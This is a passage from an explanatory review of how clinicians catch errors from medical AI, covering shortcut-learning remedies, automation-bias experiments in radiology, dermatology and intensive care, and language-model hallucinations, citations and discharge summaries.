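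They measure bias as the difference in sensitivity between cases where the shortcut agrees with the diagnosis and cases where it contradicts it. A difference of 0 is ideal. The figures below are for a shortcut with a 95% correlation in training.

| Training method | Chest X-rays, small square | Chest X-rays, noise | Skin images, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CutMix (swaps patches between images) | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
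| GroupDRO (optimises for the worst-off group) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Teacher trained on clean images | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Clean data only, no shortcut in training | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The teacher worked much better than the alternatives, although noise on chest X-rays remained difficult. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise destroys texture the model needs for the diagnosis. Of the recent results, theirs is the closest to retraining with expert corrections, but they knew which images were clean because they had added the shortcuts themselves. A radiologist choosing clean images from a real archive might miss a shortcut, which the teacher could then learn.

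Teams can also create the missing combinations. Xing and colleagues added X-rays with an altered view to the training data. In a comparison under the strongest correlation, changing the view altered 11.5% of the resulting model's answers and 59.3% of an untreated model's. Duplicating the rare combinations did not keep the rate as low, a less encouraging result for rebalancing than Müller and Berens found. But the measurement relied on generated images, so a model trained on similar images may have had an advantage. A test on real X-rays with the correlation reversed would provide stronger evidence.

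New data is the most dependable remedy when it includes patients missing from the old data, such as people with an untreated collapsed lung, but it is slow to collect. Redesigning the detector may partly help. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built one that first outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to show a collapse. They report comparable performance on x-rays with and without chest tubes.

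Restricting how a model is used requires no retraining. The skin-marking study recommends keeping ink out of images intended for a classifier, which a clinic can do by photographing the mole before anyone draws on it. This takes little effort, but it depends on all staff remembering the rule. Restriction would not help with the chest-drain model, because the patients for whom it works are those whose collapsed lungs doctors have already found.

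After applying any remedy, a team should repeat the tests on data it did not use for the repair. Achara and colleagues cite growing evidence that the gains from such methods do not necessarily last when the data changes. The COVID-19 network described earlier did no better on outside images after its developers cropped out the text markers.

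## Catching wrong predictions case by case

Even after audits and repairs, a model will sometimes be wrong, either because the tests missed a shortcut or because it makes a random mistake. The clinician who sees the output is often the last person who can stop an error from affecting a patient. Researchers have tested how well clinicians catch these errors by showing them predictions, some of them wrong, and recording their decisions. Clinicians followed most of the wrong advice in some experiments and rejected most of it in others.

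### A fault visible on the heat map

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

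Each clinician was due to see two cases without a model, three with a sound model and three with a biased one. About half of them, chosen at random, also got heat maps with the predictions. MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the three biases:

- Pneumonia: the model always gave a high likelihood if the patient was 80 or older.
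- Heart failure: it always gave a high likelihood if the patient's body-mass index was 30 or more.
- COPD: it always gave a high likelihood if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

A clinician met only one of these biases. The predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the sound model.

Without a model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

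| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, they would have recovered less than two thirds of the loss.

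The registration defines accuracy over all three diagnoses, although only one of them was biased. If the researchers calculated the 11.3-point loss this way, and accuracy on the other two diagnoses stayed the same, the loss on the biased diagnosis alone was about 34 points.

The maps did show that something was wrong. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the biased pneumonia model was actually trained to predict age. For one patient without pneumonia, its map marked the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. For the heart-failure bias, the map highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

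Each of these clinicians saw at most three maps from the biased model, too few to reveal much of a pattern, and had to make a diagnosis each time. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said the problem is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A highlighted collar bone helps only someone who realises that bones reveal age and that age should not determine the diagnosis.

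### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

Radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports each group of radiologists' years of experience.

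| Group | Average experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the last two columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first of those columns. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have graded the same images without one.

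*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 MR angiography scans of the brain, once with AI findings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, one or two unusually cautious people could account for much of the difference between groups.

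A model can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at these cases, which suggests that some of the errors happened before the radiologists had formed an opinion the AI could change.

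Checking only the diagnosis can miss some of the harm from wrong AI estimates. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, tested residents (doctors in specialist training) on breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3% of evaluations.

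### Labels that the patients' outcomes contradicted

A clinician who uses the same model for months can also learn from what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 223 people from an online survey platform who said they were physicians. Participants saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to an invented drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

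The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it did nothing for either. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
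| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients labelled "low", which made the label look correct. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover but only 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because fewer "low" patients got the drug. To notice the error, a physician had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients and ignore the overall totals.

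In the second experiment, physicians had to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often as treated ones. They could have learned this by leaving more patients untreated, but the average physician treated all but six or seven of the 30 "high" patients, which left few untreated cases to compare. Selective treatment therefore hides a model's errors, and physicians can't find them by examining individual cases more closely.

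These physicians may have had good reasons to defer. They knew nothing about the disease except the label and the outcomes, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't completely separate bias from sensible deference, but point out that the physicians' final ratings should have reflected the outcomes more than they did.

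The experiments also had no group with labels from a human source, so they don't show that AI labels are more persuasive than human ones. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, so medical training apparently didn't prevent it. In the first experiment, physicians who called the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than others did, which suggests that a hospital can't find its over-reliant staff by asking how much they trust the system.

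### Two ways for an error to get through

In *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) use two terms from the researchers they were answering. In a *false confirmation error*, the model's output matches the reviewer's wrong answer. In a *false conflict error*, the reviewer gives up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

They counted both in data from 109 clinicians who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed each lesion first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with a classifier that explained its answers. The classifier was right in 80.4% of the 1,508 cases.

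| Classifier | Clinician alone | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 359 | 199 | 160 |
| Wrong | Right | 146 | 82 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 19 | 131 |

By these counts, the clinicians caught 101 of the classifier's 296 errors, a detection rate of 34%. Of the 195 they missed, 131 were false confirmations and 64 were false conflicts. Two thirds of the missed errors were therefore in cases that the clinicians had also got wrong alone. Telling them to trust their own judgment would not have helped in those cases, because they would have needed new evidence, such as a biopsy or a colleague's opinion.

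Clinicians resisted wrong advice 56% of the time, but the classifier may not have caused all 64 false conflicts. People sometimes change their minds about an image after two weeks regardless of advice. When the clinician and the classifier were both right, clinicians still switched to a wrong answer 7% of the time. If a similar share of the 146 correct first answers would have changed without the classifier's influence, that would account for about ten of the 64.

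The false override rate was 18%. Because of these overrides, the clinicians' final accuracy was 72.6%, better than their 66.2% alone but worse than the classifier's 80.4%.

Skill did not protect people here as clearly as it did in the mammography experiment. Wies and colleagues separated out the 15 clinicians who had done best alone and the 20 who had done worst. Their counts give these figures:

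| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the classifier | Detection rate | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 15 | 87% | 81% | 38% | 54% |
| Worst 20 | 47% | 64% | 34% | 75% |

The best clinicians did worse with the classifier, and the weakest did much better. Some of this would have happened without any classifier, because some people in the top group had probably been lucky the first time, and lucky scores tend to fall on a second attempt. The resistance figures also come from only 26 cases in the top group and 24 in the bottom group, so they are weak evidence that good clinicians are easier to mislead. They are still a reason to measure how a tool affects a department's best readers, who have the most correct answers that a wrong prediction could change.

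### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Doctors did much better in simulations of intensive care. In Nagendran and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, the patient was a mannequin and an experimenter played the bedside nurse. Each doctor dealt with six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

1. The doctor reviewed the patient's data and examined the mannequin.
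2. The nurse asked how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour.
3. The doctor saw an AI recommendation with an explanation. Some of the recommendations were safe and others were unsafe.
4. The doctor decided on the final dose.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor et al., 2025) also studied the safety of doctors' decisions in a physical simulation. The doctors generally rejected the AI's unsafe recommendations.

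This is good evidence that trained people don't simply obey a machine, but the cases were favourable to them. Three doctors on the research team designed the six scenarios around common kinds of sepsis. They first tested the cases on other intensive-care doctors, whose judgments about which recommendations were safe matched theirs 93% of the time. The simulations therefore tested whether doctors would reject doses that their colleagues could easily recognise as dangerous. Doctors might well have accepted a dose that was only somewhat too high.

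### Explanations in a specialist's own terms

Dermatology provides some of the better evidence for explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier trained on features that dermatologists had marked in images. The classifier named the signs of melanoma it found and showed where they were. This gives a dermatologist something more specific to check than a highlighted area.

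Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the classifier's answer alone, then again with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the images with explanations second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

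The result also doesn't show that explanations helped anyone catch an error. Accuracy can rise because people reject more wrong answers or because they accept more right ones. In the data that Wies and colleagues analysed, explanations seemed to make clinicians slightly more likely to accept right answers. Among the 359 cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the classifier was right, the clinician ended up wrong 170 times without explanations and 160 times with them.

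Other specialists have also reacted very differently to the same explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model made its own estimates by comparing parts of each image with parts of images from its training data. The participants' average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, and some participants got worse. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations were added, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

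Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants in advance, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful tended to be the ones who had improved. When shown explanations, the group ignored model estimates that were better than their own more than twice as often as they followed ones that were worse. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most of these clinicians would have done better by deferring to it more. However, they had no training in estimating fetal age by eye, so their caution may not be typical of people doing their usual work.

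He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each recommendation. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommendation, and 0.89 with both the recommendation and the explanation. Only the four less experienced clinicians, who had one to three years in practice, improved significantly.

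The researchers then took ten cases and, without telling the clinicians, replaced the explanations with nonsense by shuffling the factors and their supposed effects. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a plausible rare case. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior doctors. The recommended doses had not changed, so at least some clinicians were letting the explanations affect how they used the doses.

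This could mean that they noticed the nonsense and lost faith in the system, which would be sensible even if it led to a worse dose, or that they believed the nonsense. The published measure can't distinguish between these explanations because He and colleagues combined dose accuracy and the clinician's confidence into one score.

### What makes an error easier to catch

The clearest difference between the intensive-care simulations and the less favourable experiments is that the bad advice in the simulations was more obviously wrong. An intensive-care doctor can compare a dangerous dose with the range they would normally consider, whereas a mammogram grade that is one or two categories off is much more plausible. In the respiratory-failure trial, clinicians were wrong about 27% of the time even without a model, so they often had no firm opinion to compare with a bad prediction.

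Errors from shortcuts may be especially plausible. Older patients get pneumonia more often, and heart failure is more common in people with obesity. A model that relies on age to detect pneumonia will therefore raise false alarms about older patients, in whom a doctor already half expects the disease. This likely leads doctors to confirm some wrong predictions, although the respiratory-failure trial did not test this separately. A random mistake might be easier to notice if it concerned a healthy 25-year-old.

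Independent evidence also matters, but having it is not enough. It seems to protect reviewers when it clearly contradicts the output for the patient in question. The intensive-care doctors had a patient to examine and worked out a prescription before they saw the AI's. The clinicians in the respiratory-failure trial had each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray, but this evidence often fitted more than one diagnosis, and the biased model still misled them. In the drug experiments, the evidence was decisive only when a physician combined the results of many patients.

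Experience is the only one of these factors that the studies compared directly, and more experience mostly helped. More experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better on mammograms and brain scans, and the insulin system's faulty explanations harmed junior doctors' performance most. But experience may help partly through the other factors, since an error that looks subtle to a resident can be glaring to someone who has read mammograms for 15 years. None of the experiments varied how glaring the error was while keeping the task and the clinicians the same, so this explanation of the difference is an interpretation.

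### Error rates in experiments and in practice

Many of these results come from invented or deliberately damaged systems, which were wrong much more often than a hospital would knowingly accept.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Dratsch) | Purported AI | 12 of the 40 test cases |
| Respiratory failure (Jabbour) | Sound and deliberately biased models | Biased model in 3 of 6 assisted cases |
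| Invented drug (Vinas) | Invented labels | The labels never carried any information |
| Intensive care (Nagendran) | Recommendations chosen to be safe or unsafe | Set by the researchers |
| Melanoma (Wies) | Working classifier | 296 of 1,508 cases |

These studies could overstate or understate how many errors clinicians catch at work. Participants who see many bad suggestions may become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in a hospital where the model is wrong once a week, where they might stop checking. But clinicians in an online survey know that no patient will suffer, so they may put less effort into a doubtful case than they would on a ward.

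The experiments also provide little evidence on whether a tool does more good than harm overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the evidence of harm from reliance as tentative, because it comes from single studies or limited designs, and finds stronger evidence of benefit in detection tasks. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists may still have followed some of the AI's mistakes, but its help outweighed them.

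The respiratory-failure trial allows a rough estimate of where the balance lies. Suppose a share p of a hospital's cases gets biased predictions and the rest get sound ones, with the same effects on accuracy as in the trial. Without heat maps, the model leaves average accuracy unchanged when

2.9 × (1 − p) = 11.3 × p

which gives a p of about 20%. With heat maps, the figures are 4.4 and 9.1, and p is about 33%. A model that is biased in 5% of cases would therefore raise average accuracy. But if the bias concerns age, nearly all of the harm falls on patients over 80, for whom the pneumonia prediction is always high, and the hospital's average would give no sign of it.

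## Catching errors in text written by language models

The clinicians in those experiments mostly reviewed a diagnosis, a score or a dose. Many doctors now also consult large language models such as ChatGPT, which answer in prose. An answer may contain a diagnosis, several sentences of reasons and a few citations. These models can also draft a patient's discharge summary. Any sentence they write may be wrong, even if the conclusion is right. But a sentence is often easier to check than a highlighted patch on an X-ray, because a reader can look up the cited guideline or compare the summary with the patient's chart.

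### What a reader can and cannot check

Some systems search a library before they answer, so that they can cite real documents. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant of this kind, called CORA. It answers a multiple-choice question as follows:

1. A language model plans a search and retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook.
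2. It judges whether the passages are sufficient. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in all.
3. A ranking program selects the ten most relevant passages.
4. A second language model reads them, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

A physician can open a listed passage and check whether it supports the answer, but can't tell whether the passage influenced the answer, because the list is also text written by the model. On a benchmark of 2,207 questions, the language model that CORA used in the physician study was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate without any passages, so it could apparently have answered most of the questions without the sources it cited.

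The same problem affects the reasons that language models give. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to explain why a doctor's diagnosis matched a patient's complaints. GPT-3.5 had no part in the diagnosis, so its explanation could not be a record of how the doctor reached it. Three experienced doctors nevertheless accepted more of the diagnoses when they saw the explanations. One accepted 455 of 479 with explanations and 414 without.

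A model's explanation of its own answer may reflect how it reached that answer, but a reader can't assume so. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, and concludes that such explanations are of little help in verifying its reasoning. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-4 sometimes gave the right diagnosis with a wrong explanation. In the physician's newsletter *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) warns that a doctor who reviews an answer may be judging a plausible explanation rather than an auditable account of the model's reasoning.

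Written reasons are therefore a poor way to find a shortcut. A model that guesses pneumonia from a patient's age could still write a convincing paragraph about shadows in the lungs. It seems best to treat each reason as a claim about the patient or the medical literature, and to check it as one would check a colleague's.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues tested CORA with 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions. For each question, they first chose an answer on their own, a form of cognitive forcing (making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's). They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

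Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. The published figures imply these counts:

| CORA | Physician alone | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

A second look alone is unlikely to explain much of the gain, although no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. If it helped much, physicians should have corrected a few of the 44 answers that both they and CORA got wrong, but they corrected none (last row).

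The physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, a detection rate of 34%. This happens to match the rate in the melanoma data that Wies and colleagues analysed. Their false override rate was about 10%. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer in place of a wrong one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
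| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Caught CORA's error, whatever the first answer | 8 of 46 (17%) | 23 of 46 (50%) |

The physicians judged at least one citation supportive in half of the decisions where CORA was wrong, compared with about 81% when it was right. According to Chanda and colleagues, no source could have supported the wrong answers. They suggest that the physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that prove an answer from those that only discuss the relevant disease or drug.

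Following a citation that seemed to support CORA was still the better choice on average. In decisions where there was such a citation and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. But the errors that get through this way look well documented, so they may also persuade a colleague who checks the record later.

The lack of a supportive citation was a useful sign that CORA's answer might be wrong. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions, and the researchers used the majority rating. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions with a supportive citation and 65.8% of those without one.

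The difference between 92.0% and 34.8% is based on only 48 decisions. It is large enough that it's unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to abandon correct answers. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so physicians who already doubted their own choice may have been more likely both to see support in the passages and to switch. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly pair correct and incorrect answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their subject, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

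### Invented statements and AI-literacy training

Language models also produce made-up statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

They also did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. This is worrying for hospitals that expect staff to read more carefully when a mistake would be more dangerous. But no real patient was at risk, and Ashoo cautions against applying the figures to experienced physicians.

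Older evidence suggests that experienced doctors also miss many errors. Umerenkov and colleagues asked their three doctors whether each explanation contained an error. At least one doctor objected to 115 of 388 explanations of the human doctors' diagnoses, but a majority objected to only 20, and many of the objections that only one doctor raised were valid. A researcher on the team with medical training later reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had rejected and found invented symptoms in 24 of them. The doctors had mentioned invented symptoms in their comments on 12. A reader could have found the invented symptoms by comparing the explanation with the patient's list of complaints.

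One possible remedy is to teach doctors about these failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, April 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

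| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the three sound recommendations were equally useful to both groups, the whole loss came from the other three cases, where it averaged about 28 points on the reasoning score. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did may have been larger.

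The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to errors after 20 hours of training, though perhaps less so than before. Ashoo concludes from it that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point difference may come from help that the second group did not get rather than harm from the errors.

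### Emergency discharge summaries

A doctor reviewing a draft summary of a visit can check most of it against the chart or their own memory. This should make errors easier to catch, and for some kinds of error it does. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either a discharge document that staff assembled from a standard template or one that a language model drafted and a doctor reviewed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 with a model's draft.

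The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 additions that the record didn't support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%).

One likely reason is that a doctor who has just treated a child will notice a test or symptom that never occurred, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation is based on something the doctor did write. "RA", for example, can mean "room air" or "right atrium", and a tired reader may read the intended meaning into either. Yesil concludes that hospitals can't judge the quality of review by counting edits. They need to compare the drafts with the signed versions and look for errors that remain.

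The remaining errors seem to have done little harm. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as serious, and families understood their instructions about equally well with either kind of document. However, with only 58 drafts, serious errors could affect as many as one document in 20 and still, by chance, not have appeared in the sample.

Omissions may be harder to catch than additions or abbreviations, because nothing in the draft looks wrong. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 adult emergency visits in San Francisco. Of these, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Most of the errors had low potential for harm. The omissions were mostly in the patient's history and the examination findings, while the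 hallucinations were most common in the plan for further care. A reviewer with little time could use this pattern to decide where to look. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the percentages are probably out of date, but a reviewer still has to check the chart to find what is missing.

Editing can also remove useful material. In South Korea, six emergency physicians wrote 300 notes by hand and edited another 300 that a language model had drafted. JUCM, a trade journal for urgent care, reports that the edited notes were more complete than the handwritten ones (4.23 against 4.03 on a five-point scale) but less complete than the model's unedited drafts (4.34). The edited notes also scored higher than the handwritten ones for correctness, so they were better overall than notes the doctors wrote themselves.

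### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases to diagnose, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

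| Output | Change in radiologists' accuracy | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with a wrong explanation.

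Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. The figures fit this conclusion when the comparison is with the list of five, but not when it is with a bare diagnosis, since radiologists in both of those groups followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. The 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis must have come largely from other sources. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not, which could account for several points. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses somewhat more often when they were given the reasoning.

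When the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. When they looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 95.8% with the list. They note that this comparison leaves out cases in which the kind of output could have mattered most.

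The radiologists also showed little sign of judging an answer by the quality of its reasoning. They followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was wrong. They may have confirmed those diagnoses from the images and paid little attention to the text.

The result for the list of five is more surprising, because doctors normally consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other diagnoses. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases in this group and only four in the step-by-step group, so the two groups of radiologists did not face the same errors.

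### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Accuracy can rise a lot even if reviewers catch few errors, as long as the model is right more often than they are. CORA's physicians adopted 64% of the right answers they had missed and gave up 35% of their own right answers when CORA was wrong. At those rates, CORA would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong in less than about 64% of the cases where exactly one of them was right. In the study, it was wrong in 22% of those cases. The dermatology and radiology experiments both found gains of about 12 points, but neither shows that written support helps people reject bad advice better than a bare answer does. The AI-literacy trial found a loss because it compared flawed advice with perfect advice.

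The reviewers also had different evidence to check the text against. The radiologists had the images and an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The emergency doctors had the child's record, and usually caught additions that conflicted with it. CORA's physicians had a written question and passages that often seemed to favour the wrong answer. Evidence about the patient that did not come from the model seems to have helped, as in the intensive-care simulations.

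Knowledge of the field probably matters for the same reason, since readers who lack it may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having no explanation.

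### Checking one answer

Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into three steps: the sources, their interpretation and the conclusion. The last step is worth splitting, because a conclusion can follow from the evidence and still be wrong for the patient. Suppose a model recommends doxycycline tablets over ivermectin cream for a woman with rosacea, and cites a trial.

1. *The source exists.* Find the trial independently, not through the model's description of it. If it doesn't exist, disregard the claim that depends on it.
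2. *The source says what the model claims.* Read the relevant passage, including who took part and what the researchers compared. Here the trial did find that doxycycline reduced patients' spots.
3. *The conclusion follows.* Ask whether the passage would convince someone who had not seen the model's answer. This trial compared doxycycline with a placebo, so it provides no reason to prefer it to ivermectin.
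4. *The conclusion fits this patient.* Go back to the patient and the chart, and look for facts that the answer leaves out. This patient is pregnant, and doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy.

The first step takes about a minute, and a librarian or another program can do it. It is also the least informative, since CORA's passages came from a real library and even its wrong answers had real sources. The third and fourth steps need a clinician. For a draft summary, the source is the chart. The second step then means checking each statement and each expanded abbreviation against the original notes, and the fourth means reading the chart for what the draft omits.

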